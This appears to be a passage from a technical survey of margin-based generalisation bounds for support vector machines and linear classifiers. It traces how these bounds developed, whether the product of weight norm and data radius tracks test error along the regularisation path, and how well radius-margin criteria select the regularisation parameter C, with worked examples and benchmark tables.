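Researchers later looked for bounds that hold with high probability and for every weight vector, even when some training points are close to the boundary or on the wrong side. Let s be the share of training points with a geometric margin of at most γ, and let K = (R/γ)². In each result below, the test error is at most s plus another term.

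Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the first such bounds for support vector machines in 1999. They used the fat-shattering dimension, which K limits and which counts how many points a class can label in every possible way with a given margin. In 2002, Bartlett and Mendelson's Rademacher argument removed the logarithms from the non-separable case. Langford and Shawe-Taylor's *PAC-Bayes & Margins*, published the same year, bounds the error of a random classifier drawn from a distribution around w. The bound increases with the distance between that distribution and one fixed before seeing the data. Its constants are 9 or 18, whereas earlier work had constants of 1,000 or left them unstated.

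McAllester's *Simplified PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds* (2003) turned that result into an explicit formula. The formula interpolates between a fast rate for separable data and a slow rate for other data, but it includes a term of about √(log n/n) even when s is zero. Grønlund and colleagues removed that term in 2020. Kasper Green Larsen and Natascha Schalburg then reduced the remaining logarithms in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (a halfspace is one side of a hyperplane).

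The last two columns evaluate the formulas for K = 25 and n = 10,000, with every constant factor set to 1 and the terms in δ omitted. The values therefore show only how the formulas scale and are not valid bounds.

| Year | Added to s | s = 0 | s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | K log²n/n if s = 0, otherwise the square root of that | 0.212 | 0.461 |
| 2002 (Rademacher) | √(K/n) | 0.050 | 0.050 |
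| 2003 | √(sK log n/n) + K log n/n + √(log n/n) | 0.053 | 0.087 |
| 2020 | √(sK log n/n) + K log n/n | 0.023 | 0.057 |
| 2025 | √(sK(1 + log(1/s))/n) + K(1 + log(n/K))/n | 0.017 | 0.040 |

Every row depends on the data and the classifier only through s and K. Over twenty-six years, the logarithms and the way the terms combine changed, but the ratio stayed the same.

The 2020 proof gives another explanation of why K behaves like a number of dimensions. It projects inputs and weight vectors at random into about K log n dimensions, then rounds the projected weights to a grid. Most margins change by less than γ/2, so a classifier with a margin of γ on most points keeps a positive margin on most of them. Because the grid is finite, a union bound can cover every classifier on it. When γ is larger, a coarser approximation is enough, so fewer dimensions are needed.

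Rounding spoils the margins of some points, and the 2020 proof accounts for all of them in its bound. Larsen and Schalburg observe that the damage is similar on training points and new points, so it largely cancels. They use Rademacher complexity to bound only the difference, which lets them project into fewer dimensions.

In full, their theorem states that for some constant c, with probability at least 1 − δ, every w and every γ between R/√n and R satisfy

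test error ≤ s + c·√(s·(K(1 + log(1/s)) + 1 + log(1/δ))/n) + c·(K(1 + log(n/K)) + 1 + log(1/δ))/n.

The leading s counts every training point within γ of the boundary as an error, even if w labels it correctly. The square-root term reflects the chance variation in s, which is typically about √(s/n) for n random points, and its factor involving K allows for the choice of w after seeing the data. This term disappears when s is zero, but the final term remains because a vector can separate the training points by a wide margin and still misclassify inputs that the sample missed. The final term falls almost as fast as 1/n. The terms in δ allow for an unlucky sample and do not depend on K.

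Since γ can be any value in the range, we can set it to 1/‖w‖. K is then (‖w‖R)², and s is the share of training points with a margin of at most 1. Doubling the norm product ‖w‖R roughly doubles the main term if many points have small margins, and multiplies the remaining term by almost four if none do. The theorem does not give a value for c, so we can use it to see how the error bound scales but not to calculate the bound for a particular classifier.

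### What the lower bound proves

Grønlund and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form as the 2025 upper bound. For suitable values of R/γ, n and s, there is a distribution on which, with a fixed positive probability, some w has small margins on at most a fraction s of the training points and a test error within a constant factor of the upper bound. So no bound that uses only these quantities and holds for all distributions and all weight vectors can improve on the 2025 bound by more than a constant factor.

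The construction for s = 0 shows that this implies little about ordinary training. Every label is +1. There are about 11,000 n/log n possible inputs, all equally likely. Each has two nonzero coordinates, one shared by all inputs and one private to that input. A sample of n points probably misses at least K of the possible inputs. The bad vector w puts a small positive weight on the shared coordinate and larger negative weights on the private coordinates of about K/16 missed inputs. It gives every training point a geometric margin of at least γ but mislabels those missed inputs, so its test error is of order K log n/n.

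A support vector machine would not return this vector. Its weight vector is a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by its label and a nonnegative coefficient, so here all its weights are zero or positive. It therefore labels every input correctly, including those outside the training sample. The lower bound concerns the worst vector that fits the sample, and Grønlund and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm may do much better.

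They therefore prove a second result about algorithms. For any learning algorithm, there is a distribution that allows a margin of γ on all but a small share of the points, but on which the algorithm's test error exceeds that share by at least order K/n with probability at least 1/100. That distribution has K perpendicular inputs. In the separable case most of them are rare, so the algorithm can only guess the labels of those it has not seen. Hanneke and Kontorovich show that on separable data the hard-margin support vector machine and the perceptron both achieve the matching upper bound, of order (K + log(1/δ))/n. The 2020 and 2025 theorems thus have an extra logarithm because they cover every w, including those that no algorithm would choose.

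These papers call a bound "tight" if some distribution makes it unavoidable, even if it is far from the true error on a given data set. Suppose one feature takes the values 1 and 100 for label +1, and −1 and −100 for label −1. The widest possible margin is 1 and R is 100, so K is 10,000, and K/n is still 1 with 10,000 training points. But any positive weight labels every input correctly, and one training example is enough to find one. *Support Vectors and Statistical Mechanics* (1999) raises this concern about distribution-independent bounds in general, because they hold even for very unfavourable data and it is unclear how tight they are in milder cases. Steinwart (2001) adds that margin bounds usually need large margins on the training set to be useful, and that it was an open question which distributions and kernels guarantee such margins.

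### The argument for penalising the squared norm

The bounds suggest a reason to train with a penalty on ‖w‖². For a given training set, R and n are fixed, so a bound can fall only if the training loss or ‖w‖ falls. Of two vectors with the same training loss, the shorter has the lower bound. Regularised training finds such vectors: the solution for a given λ is the shortest of all vectors whose average loss is no higher than its own, since a shorter one would have a lower objective. The penalty is also proportional to K, because

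(λ/2)‖w‖² = (λ/(2R²))·(‖w‖R)².

If K is treated as a data-dependent stand-in for dimension, λ sets the penalty per unit of K, and raising λ leads the solver to a solution with smaller K. This is what people mean when they say that a norm penalty controls complexity. The radius-margin criterion goes further and uses the product of weight norm and data norm to choose C.

The argument shows that regularisation improves the guarantee, but not that it improves the classifier. The guarantee is an upper limit that may lie far above the true error, so one weight vector can have a smaller limit than another and still have a higher error. The case for the penalty is strongest if real data sets resemble the distributions used to prove the lower bounds. If they do not, test error may depend on something that ‖w‖R does not measure.

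### The same margin with different error rates

In *Convergence of Large Margin Separable Linear Classification* (2000), Tong Zhang argues that the margin and largest input norm miss a property of the data distribution that the paper calls robustness. In the paper's example, the input multiplied by its label is (1, 0) with probability 1 − p and (−1, 1) with probability p. The shortest weight vector with a margin of 1 on both points is (1, 2), which has norm √5. The largest input norm, R, is √2, so the norm product is √10, about 3.16, whatever p is.

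If a sample contains both kinds, the hard-margin support vector machine finds this vector and makes no errors. If it contains only the common kind, the solution is (1, 0), which mislabels every point of the rare kind. If it contains only the rare kind, the solution mislabels all the common points. The expected test error is therefore p(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − p)pⁿ. For n = 100:

| p | Norm product for the whole distribution | Expected test error |
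|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.16 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 0.1 | 3.16 | 0.000003 |
| 0.01 | 3.16 | 0.004 |

Any formula that uses only R/γ and n gives the same value in all these cases. For any fixed p, the error falls exponentially as n grows, much faster than 1/n. To get an error of order 1/n, Zhang has to set p = 1/n, which makes the outliers rarer as the sample grows. Similarly, the lower bound of Grønlund and colleagues uses a distribution whose number of possible inputs grows with n.

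The norm product of the trained classifier tracks test error even less well in this example, because the worse classifier has the smaller product. A sample with both kinds gives a product of 3.16 and a test error of zero, while a sample with only one kind gives a product of 1 and a positive test error. This does not contradict any bound, because a bound only limits how large the error can be.

Zhang proves an exponential rate more generally, for the regularised hinge loss on a distribution that some vector separates with a positive margin. Let w_λ be the solution that infinitely much data would give. The solution from n points differs from w_λ by at most 2/λ times the error in estimating the average gradient of the hinge loss from those points. The chance that this error exceeds any fixed size falls exponentially with n. If w_λ gives every possible input a margin of at least m > 0, any vector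 closer to it than m/R also labels everything correctly, because no score can change by as much as m. The expected test error is therefore at most

2 exp(−(n/8)·λ²m²/(4R⁴ + λmR²)).

For R = 1, λ = 0.1 and m = 1, the bound is 0.09 with 10,000 points and about 10⁻¹³ with 100,000. A bound proportional to K/n would fall only tenfold.

The rate depends on λm/R², so a distribution is robust if w_λ separates it at a fairly large λ. Outliers prevent this. In the two-kind example, with p below one third, w_λ labels the rare points correctly only if λ is less than p. For p = 0.01, λ² must be below 0.0001, so the exponential decline is very slow.

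The margin bounds use R and the margins, which we can compute from the training data. Zhang's bound is harder to use in practice because λm/R² depends on the smallest margin over all possible inputs, including outliers that the sample may lack. With p = 0.01 and n = 100, there is a 37% chance that the sample has no rare points, in which case we couldn't tell from the sample that they exist.

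## How do the weight norm and the test error change as regularisation is weakened?

The regularisation strength λ is the user's most direct control over the weight norm. Changing λ does not affect the training inputs, so the data radius R stays fixed and the norm product ‖w‖R varies in proportion to ‖w‖. Whether the product tracks test error as λ changes depends on how "tracks" is defined.

### Three meanings of "tracks"

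The norm product might increase with the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error. The norm bound concerns only this gap. The product might also follow test error itself, which is what users care about. Or the product, or a bound built from it, might only have its minimum at the same λ as test error. That would be enough for choosing λ, even if the two curves had very different shapes elsewhere.

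Rank correlation measures how consistently a larger product goes with a larger gap or test error. Kendall's rank correlation compares every pair of classifiers trained at several values of λ. It counts the pairs in which the classifier with the larger product also has the larger error, subtracts the number in which it has the smaller error, and divides the difference by the total number of pairs. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and in this simple form a tie counts as zero.

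To check whether the bound and the test error are minimised at the same λ, one can compute the ratio of the two minimising values. The extra test error from using the λ that minimises the bound is often more informative, because a tenfold difference in λ hardly matters if test error is flat between the two values.

### The norm never falls as λ falls

Take two regularisation strengths λ₁ > λ₂ with exact solutions w₁ and w₂, and write L(w) for the average training loss. Each solution has the lowest objective for its own λ, so

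L(w₁) + (λ₁/2)‖w₁‖² ≤ L(w₂) + (λ₁/2)‖w₂‖²,

L(w₂) + (λ₂/2)‖w₂‖² ≤ L(w₁) + (λ₂/2)‖w₁‖².

Adding the two inequalities cancels the losses and leaves (λ₁ − λ₂)‖w₁‖² ≤ (λ₁ − λ₂)‖w₂‖². Since λ₁ − λ₂ is positive, ‖w₁‖ ≤ ‖w₂‖. The proof works for any loss, but it assumes exact solutions, so it doesn't cover a solver that stops before reaching the minimum.

The norm product therefore never decreases as λ falls. If test error first falls and then rises, the product cannot track the initial fall, and the two cannot share a minimum, because the product is smallest when λ is infinite and w is zero. Plotting test error against the norm instead of λ changes only the horizontal axis.

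A bound can track test error better than the norm alone because it also contains a training loss. Substituting ‖w₁‖ ≤ ‖w₂‖ into the second inequality gives L(w₂) ≤ L(w₁), so the training loss never rises as λ falls. The bound on test error is the sum of a training margin loss, which usually falls with L, and a norm term, which rises. This sum can fall and then rise, as test error often does.

### A path on which test error falls and then rises

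A small example produces all of these curves. Each input belongs to one category and has two nonzero features, a constant 1 and a 1 that marks its category, so R is √2. One common category holds 20% of all inputs, all labelled −1. Each of 80 rare categories holds 1% of all inputs, and 90% of its inputs are labelled +1. Suppose the training set has 100 points, with 20 from the common category and one from each rare category. Eight of the 80 rare-category points are labelled −1.

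The table gives the exact hinge-loss solutions. The last column is the average ramp loss plus the norm term 2‖w‖R/√n. It leaves out the confidence term, which is the same for every λ.

| λ | Weight norm | Training error | Test error | Average ramp loss | Norm term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 28% | 28% | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| 0.45 | 1.09 | 28% | 28% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 2.23 | 8% | 8% | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
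| 0.01 | 3.71 | 0% | 14.4% | 0.07 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| 0.001 | 5.71 | 0% | 14.4% | 0 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

When λ is large, the shared feature dominates and the classifier predicts +1 everywhere, so it gets the whole common category wrong. Once λ drops below about 0.21, it labels that category correctly and its test error falls to 8%, the lowest any classifier can achieve on this distribution. Below about 0.012, it also fits the eight unusual labels, so it predicts −1 in eight categories where nine in ten new points are +1.

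The norm product tracks the generalisation gap quite well here. The gap is zero for the three largest values of λ and 14.4 points for the other two, which gives a rank correlation of 0.6, with no pair in the wrong order. The norm product's rank correlation with test error is −0.4, but it changes to +0.67 if the two largest values of λ are dropped, because test error only rises as λ decreases over the remaining range. The sign of a correlation along the path can therefore depend on which values of λ the experimenter tries.

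The sum in the last column falls and then rises as regularisation is weakened, but it starts rising too early. Its minimum over all λ is at 0.45, where test error is still 28%, 20 points above the lowest available. If the norm term were 60% as large, the minimum would move to about 0.1, where test error is 8%. Where the minimum falls depends on the constant in front of the norm term, which comes from a worst-case proof.

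The norm can track test error even less closely when the features change as well as λ. For regression with squared loss, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* that a model with fewer parameters than training points and a model with more can have the same norm but different test errors, and that the larger model then has the lower error.

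### How long the weight vector becomes

The limit ‖w‖ ≤ √(2/λ) for the hinge loss came from the zero vector's loss of 1. With the logistic loss, the zero vector has a loss of log 2, so the same argument gives

‖w‖ ≤ √(2 log 2/λ), or about 1.18/√λ.

This cap grows without limit as λ falls. Whether the norm itself does depends on the data and the loss.

Suppose that half of the training inputs are x = 1, the other half are x = −1, and each label equals its input. These data are separable, and with a single weight w, every training point has margin w. The logistic objective is log(1 + e^(−w)) + (λ/2)w², which is minimised where λw = 1/(1 + e^w). Flipping one label in ten at each input makes the data non-separable and changes the condition to 1/(1 + e^(−w)) = 0.9 − λw. With λ = 0, the solution is then w = log 9, about 2.20.

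| λ | Cap for the logistic loss | Norm, logistic loss, separable | Norm, logistic loss, 10% of labels flipped | Norm, hinge loss, separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.72 | 1.63 | 1.24 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 37.2 | 5.25 | 2.17 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 372 | 9.28 | 2.20 | 1 |

Every classifier in the table predicts +1 for x = 1 and −1 for x = −1. If new points come from the same source as the training points, the test error is 0% in both separable columns and 10% in the flipped one, whatever λ is. In the separable logistic column, the norm product grows almost sixfold with no change in the predictions. Multiplying the weights by hand had the same effect earlier, but here each weight vector is the exact result of regularised training.

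With flipped labels, the norm levels off because larger weights would increase the loss on the flipped points more than they would reduce it on the others. In the *Supplementary Materials for "Warm Start for Parameter Selection of Linear Classifiers"*, Chu, Ho and colleagues state the general rule that if an unregularised solution exists, its norm is an upper limit on the norm at every C. This also follows from the two inequalities above when λ₂ is zero.

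Data that are not separable can still lack an unregularised solution. Suppose one word in a text collection appears only in documents labelled +1. Raising that word's weight always lowers the logistic loss on those documents and does not affect the rest. The loss then has no finite minimiser, and the norm grows without limit as λ falls towards zero, however much the two classes overlap in the remaining documents. In a collection with over a million features, at least one word probably appears in only one class.

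On separable data, the weight norm grows slowly as λ shrinks. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2023) analyses training on a sequence of tasks with the exponential loss e^(−m), where m is the margin. Its theorem covers ordinary training as the case of a single task. For almost all separable data sets, the solution is close to log(1/λ)·ŵ, with an error of order log log(1/λ). Here ŵ is the hard-margin support vector machine's solution, the shortest vector that gives every training point a margin of at least 1. In the example, ŵ is 1, so log(1/λ)·ŵ is 2.30, 6.91 and 11.51. The logistic solutions are smaller by 0.67, 1.66 and 2.23. Cutting λ by a factor of 100 multiplies the cap by 10 but adds only about 4 to the norm.

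The hinge loss, by contrast, is exactly zero once the margin reaches 1. Increasing the norm further would raise the penalty without lowering the loss, so the norm stops at 1 in the example and at ‖ŵ‖ on separable data in general.

Much of the logistic norm's growth need not loosen the bound. At λ = 0.00001 every margin is 9.28, far above the ramp loss's threshold of 1. Dividing the weight by 9.28 keeps the ramp loss at zero and cuts the norm product from 9.28 to 1. Bounds that hold for all margin thresholds at once allow for this rescaling. For a separating classifier, they can use the ratio of R to the smallest geometric margin, and this ratio is 1 at every λ in the example. An experimenter who records ‖w‖R without this adjustment will see complexity rise while the best available bound stays flat.

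### Where the vector points

Test error depends only on the direction of w, so it can change along the regularisation path only if that direction changes. With the hinge loss and λ of at least R², no training margin exceeds 1, so every point has equal weight in the solution, which is exactly the average of the vectors yᵢxᵢ divided by λ. Raising λ from R² to 10R² therefore divides the norm by ten without changing any prediction.

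When regularisation is very weak and the data are separable, the points nearest the boundary determine the solution. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004) proved in *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier* that, for the exponential and logistic losses with a limit on the ℓ1 norm, the solution approaches the separating hyperplane with the largest margin relative to that norm as the limit is loosened. In *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, they give a condition on the loss that also covers the hinge loss and the Euclidean penalty. The loss must vanish so quickly that, as the margin approaches some value T, the ratio of the loss at any fixed smaller fraction of the margin to the loss at the margin itself grows without bound. T is 1 for the hinge loss and infinite for the logistic loss.

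The proof for the logistic loss compares two weight vectors of equal norm that both separate the data but have different smallest geometric margins. When the norm is large, the point with the smallest margin dominates each vector's loss, so the vector with the wider margin has the lower total loss. The norm of the fitted weights grows without limit as λ falls towards zero, so their direction approaches the one with the widest margin.

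The direction with the widest margin may not have the lowest training loss until regularisation is extremely weak. Suppose two directions have smallest geometric margins of 1 and 0.9 on 10,000 training points. At weight norm t, the average loss is at most e^(−t) for the wider-margin direction and at least about e^(−0.9t)/10,000 for the other. These bounds guarantee that the wider-margin direction has lower loss only when t exceeds 92. If 1 is the widest margin available, the norm is roughly log(1/λ), so reaching 92 requires a λ below 10⁻⁴⁰. The wider-margin direction can gain the advantage much sooner if many points share the smallest margin, but the limit as λ approaches zero may still not describe the classifiers that people train.

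For separable data and the logistic loss, the norm product goes to infinity as regularisation is weakened, while R divided by the smallest geometric margin approaches its lowest possible value. The weakly regularised classifiers are therefore the most complex on the path when measured by the norm product, but the classifier they approach is the simplest of all those that separate the data when measured by the margin ratio.

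Neither measure settles whether the limiting classifier predicts well, which Rosset and colleagues called the most interesting statistical question raised by their result. Statistical intuition and some earlier experiments suggested to them that regularised models should do better, although they had also seen margin maximisation give reasonable models without overfitting. Hastie favoured regularisation for many problems. In the slides *Regularization Paths* (2006), he wrote that the maximum-margin endpoint is not always of interest and that "somewhere along the path is often better". In *The Entire Regularization Path for the Support Vector Machine*, Hastie, Rosset and colleagues (2004) objected to the common practice of leaving C at its default, which often gives the least restrictive model, and argued that the choice of C can be critical. If test error is often lowest partway along the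 path, a quantity that only rises will often fail to show where that minimum is.

### Rising test loss and falling test error

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found the same limit in training with no penalty at all. They ran gradient descent on the logistic loss with a small fixed step size. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder,

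and for almost all separable data sets the remainder stays bounded. The number of steps plays the part that 1/λ plays on the regularisation path: the norm grows logarithmically and the direction approaches that of ŵ.

The training loss falls like 1/t, but the distance between the direction of w(t) and that of ŵ usually falls only like 1/log t. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The classifier's margin can therefore keep improving long after the training loss has become tiny.

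Test loss can rise as the norm grows. If ŵ misclassifies a new point, the score on that point becomes increasingly wrong, and its logistic loss grows in proportion to log t. Soudry and colleagues prove that one such point in a validation set (held-out data for monitoring training) makes the validation loss grow at least logarithmically. Validation error may keep falling, because it doesn't depend on the size of the scores.

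They illustrated this with a convolutional neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The table below gives the norm of the network's last layer. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the final column is validation error minus training error.

| Epoch | Norm | Validation loss | Training error | Validation error | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
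| 50 | 13.6 | 0.52 | 4% | 12.4% | 8.4 |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.55 | 1.2% | 10.4% | 9.2 |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.77 | 0.6% | 11.1% | 10.5 |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.77 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 9.0 |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 1.01 | 0% | 8.92% | 8.9 |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 1.18 | 0% | 8.9% | 8.9 |

The norm doubles and the validation loss more than doubles, while validation error drops by 3.5 points. Across these six epochs, the norm's rank correlation is 0.93 with validation loss, −0.87 with validation error and −0.2 with the gap. Someone who looked only at the loss would conclude that the norm predicts performance on new data very well.

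However, this is a single run of a neural network, and the features feeding its last layer kept changing during training. The run also varies training time, not λ. It illustrates the theorem well but is weak evidence about how linear classifiers behave as λ varies.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, study the regularisation path for logistic regression with the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². In their model, the two classes have Gaussian inputs with opposite means and the same covariance. The test error of a weight vector w is Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and a measures how well w lines up with the best possible vector. Multiplying w by a positive number does not change a.

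Logistic regression also predicts a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), that the label is +1. The probabilities are calibrated if, say, 70% of the points with a prediction of 0.7 are +1. In this model, they are calibrated when the standard deviation of the scores within each class equals a. For a classifier with a test error of 10%, a is about 2.56. If its scores have a standard deviation of 5, the test error is still 10%, but the classifier is overconfident.

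Berta and colleagues split test loss into a calibration error, which depends on both the length and direction of w, and a refinement error, which depends only on a and falls as test error falls. They then fitted logistic regressions to 2,000 simulated points with 1,000 features each, on a problem where the best possible test error was 10%. The two errors were smallest at different values of λ, and the λ with the lowest test loss was a compromise that minimised neither error.

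Rescaling w after training can remove the calibration error without changing any predicted label, so they propose choosing λ to minimise refinement error and fixing the length afterwards. This lowers test loss by 2% in this example and by up to 25% across the problems they examined. As λ falls, calibration error nearly always reaches its minimum first when most features are about equally informative, and refinement error does when only a few carry much information. The lowest test loss can therefore come at a larger or smaller λ than the lowest test error, depending on the problem.

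*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) analyses training that penalises the squared scores instead of the squared weights, which separates the weight vector's length from its direction still more clearly. In simulations with heavy-tailed and nearly Gaussian data, the norm of the best weight vector varied strongly with the strength of the penalty, but its direction, and hence its accuracy, hardly changed. The penalty mainly determines how large the scores should be, and the length of the weight vector adjusts to match.

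## Does minimising norm times data radius pick a good regularisation strength?

The product of weight norm and data radius is smallest when the weights are zero, so minimising it alone would always select infinitely strong regularisation. Around 2000, however, many users of support vector machines chose the regularisation parameter C by minimising the squared norm times the squared radius, called the radius-margin criterion. In the version that worked best, the norm includes the training errors, so the product can have a minimum at a useful value of C.

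In this section, R is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the training inputs, or their images under the feature map φ if there is a kernel. The ball can be centred anywhere, so for the inputs (3, 4) and (−3, 4), R is 3, although the largest input norm is 5.

### A bound on leave-one-out mistakes

The leave-one-out error is the share of mistakes made when each training point in turn is removed and then classified by a model trained on the other n − 1 points. It is an almost unbiased estimate of test error because its average over training sets equals the average test error of a classifier trained on n − 1 points, but computing it takes n training runs.

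Vapnik found a bound that needs only one run. If a hard-margin support vector machine separates the training data with weight vector w, then

number of leave-one-out mistakes ≤ 4R²‖w‖².

The proof starts from w = Σαᵢyᵢφ(xᵢ), where every αᵢ ≥ 0. Removing a point with αᵢ = 0 does not change w, so the new classifier still labels that point correctly. The other points, called support vectors, have a margin of exactly 1. Removing support vector p lowers its margin by at most αₚ(2R)², where 2R is the diameter of the ball. A mistake requires a drop of at least 1, so each mistake has 4R²αₚ ≥ 1, and there can be at most 4R²Σαᵢ mistakes. For the hard-margin solution, Σαᵢ = ‖w‖², which gives the bound.

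The last step makes the bound looser than necessary, because a support vector with 4R²αₚ = 50 can cause only one mistake but adds 50 to the bound. *Choosing Multiple Parameters for Support Vector Machines* (Chapelle, Vapnik and colleagues, 2002) also describes a sharper estimate, the span bound. It replaces 4R² with the squared distance from each support vector to a set of weighted combinations of the others, and counts each point at most once.

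They cared more about whether such an estimate rose and fell with test error than about its size. The radius-margin formula also has a gradient, so they could use gradient descent to adjust more than a hundred kernel parameters, too many for a grid search. Keerthi (2002), in *Efficient tuning of SVM hyperparameters using radius/margin bound and iterative algorithms*, showed that the method was practical for problems with over 10,000 support vectors.

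### Putting the training errors into the norm

Most data sets need a classifier that tolerates some errors. Let the slack ξᵢ be the amount by which point i's margin falls short of 1, or zero if it does not. The ordinary support vector machine penalises the sum of the slacks, which is the hinge loss. A common variant penalises their squares and minimises

½‖w‖² + (C/2) Σξᵢ².

This variant is a hard-margin machine in disguise. Give each training point a private coordinate, equal to yᵢ/√C for that point and zero for all others, and let the weight on it be √C·ξᵢ. The private coordinate then adds exactly ξᵢ to the point's margin and brings it up to 1. Call the extended weight vector w̃ and the radius of the extended inputs R̃. Then

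‖w̃‖² = ‖w‖² + CΣξᵢ²,

and the objective above is simply ½‖w̃‖². The inner product of two different inputs is unchanged, while that of an input with itself rises by 1/C. In matrix form, the kernel matrix K becomes K + I/C, where I is the identity matrix. A removed point's private coordinate has no weight in the retrained classifier, so the leave-one-out mistakes are those of the original machine, and Vapnik's bound gives at most 4R̃²‖w̃‖² of them.

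The extended squared radius R̃² is close to R² + 1/C. With λ = 1/(Cn), the criterion divided by n is therefore roughly

(1 + R²/(λn)) × (average squared slack + λ‖w‖²).

The left factor falls as λ rises. The right factor is twice the minimum of the regularised objective, so it never falls as λ rises. Their product can therefore rise or fall. If the data are not separable, some slack remains even when regularisation is very weak, so the right factor stays above a positive number while the left factor, and hence the product, grows without limit. If regularisation is very strong, the left factor is close to 1, but the right factor approaches its maximum, which is 1 when the classes are of equal size.

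In a small example, the minimum lies between these extremes. The training set has 100 points from the earlier example, with inputs at 1 and −1 and one label in ten flipped. The radius R is 1, so ‖w‖² equals the square of the ordinary norm product.

| C | ‖w‖² | ‖w̃‖² | R̃² | R̃²‖w̃‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00006 | 0.01 | 9,901 | 98 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 100 | 68 |
| 0.12 | 0.55 | 4.9 | 9.25 | 45 |
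| 1 | 0.63 | 37 | 1.99 | 73 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 361 | 1.10 | 396 |

The ordinary squared product of norm and radius only rises with C, and so does ‖w̃‖². The criterion falls at first because R̃² contains 1/C, which is large when C is small. At the criterion's minimum, the weights contribute 0.55 of the 4.9 in ‖w̃‖² and the slacks contribute the rest, so the criterion is closer to a penalised training loss than to a measure of weight norm.

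The bound also estimates the number of mistakes poorly. At C = 0.12, it is 182 mistakes on 100 points, while the true leave-one-out count is 10. The test error is 10% for every C in the table, so the position of the bound's minimum does not affect test error here.

### Tests on benchmark data

Duan, Keerthi and Poo (2003), in *Evaluation of simple performance measures for tuning SVM hyperparameters*, compared several quick-to-compute criteria with k-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into k parts, trains k times, leaving out a different part each time, and counts the mistakes on the left-out parts. With squared slack, the radius-margin criterion predicted the best settings very well. With linear slack, none of the quick criteria was as reliable as cross-validation. The next best were Joachims' Xi-Alpha bound, which counts the support vectors that could become mistakes if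 removed, and Wahba's generalised approximate cross-validation.

The private-coordinate trick does not work for linear slack, but the same leave-one-out argument still gives a bound. A support vector's margin now starts at 1 − ξₚ instead of 1, so a mistake requires 4R²αₚ + ξₚ ≥ 1, and there are at most 4R²Σαᵢ + Σξᵢ mistakes. Duan and colleagues used this formula.

Chung, Kao and colleagues (2002), in *Radius Margin Bounds for Support Vector Machines with the RBF Kernel*, tested both formulas on five data sets with the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)), where σ is the kernel width. They varied C and σ one at a time, holding the other fixed. The table gives test errors from the runs that varied C.

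| Data set | Squared slack: lowest | Squared slack: chosen by criterion | Linear slack: lowest | Linear slack: chosen by bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana | 11.2% | 11.2% | 10.4% | 38.4% |
| image | 2.2% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 12.9% |
| splice | 10.1% | 10.2% | 9.5% | 19.5% |
| waveform | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.2% | 14.1% |
| tree | 10.5% | 14.1% | 10.9% | 26.1% |

With squared slack, minimising the criterion gives a value of C whose test error is within one percentage point of the lowest on four of the five data sets. Minimising the linear-slack bound works badly on all five data sets. It gives values of C that are much too small, such as 0.06 on the image data set, where the best value was about 50.

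How the bounds behave at small C helps explain the difference. For two classes of equal size, the squared-slack bound approaches about 4n mistakes as C goes to zero, while the linear-slack bound approaches n. Both limits are useless as estimates, but the higher one keeps the squared-slack bound's minimum away from very small C.

Chung and colleagues therefore added a similar penalty to the linear-slack formula, and minimised

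(R² + 1/C)(‖w‖² + 2CΣξᵢ).

This is a heuristic, not a proven bound. It reduced the test error from 38.4% to 20.2% on banana and from 12.9% to 4.9% on image, but left tree at 26.1%. Searching over C and σ together worked better. On image, the error was 3.8% with linear slack and 3.0% with squared slack, and on tree it was 13.5% with both. In the longer journal version, Chung, Kao and colleagues (2003) cite having fewer support vectors as an advantage of linear slack.

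On a larger problem, ijcnn1, with 49,990 training points and 91,701 test points, minimising the criteria gave test errors of 2.9% with linear slack and 2.2% with squared slack, against 1.4% for the settings chosen by cross-validation. The classifiers chosen by the criteria were also much slower to use, because they had about 17,000 support vectors, compared with 3,370 for those chosen by cross-validation. But the search took about 26,000 seconds, far less than cross-validation.

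### Tighter bounds, worse choices

Chung and colleagues consider two tighter bounds for squared slack. The first uses the fact that the squared distance between two extended inputs is at most 4R² + 2/C, which gives 4(R² + 0.5/C)‖w̃‖². The second treats the slacks as in the linear case and gives 4(R² + 0.25/C)‖w̃‖². With the same factor of 4, the original criterion is close to 4(R² + 1/C)‖w̃‖².

In the 100-point example, these bounds reduce the smallest guaranteed number of mistakes from 182 to 100 and then to 56, so they are real improvements as bounds. But the C that minimises them also falls, from 0.12 to 0.083 and then to 0.055, because the penalty on small C is weaker. Chung and colleagues proved that the chosen C falls in this way, and measured what it did to test error with σ fixed:

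| Data set | Original criterion | With 0.5/C | With 0.25/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| banana | 11.2% | 11.5% | 11.8% |
| image | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| splice | 10.1% | 12.5% | 48.0% |
| waveform | 10.0% | 10.5% | 11.2% |

Each tightening of the bound raised the test error on every data set in the table. Choosing the kernel width with C fixed could also lead to a high test error. On the image data set, the tightest bound had two local minima, and the lower one was at a very large width where the test error was 27.2%.

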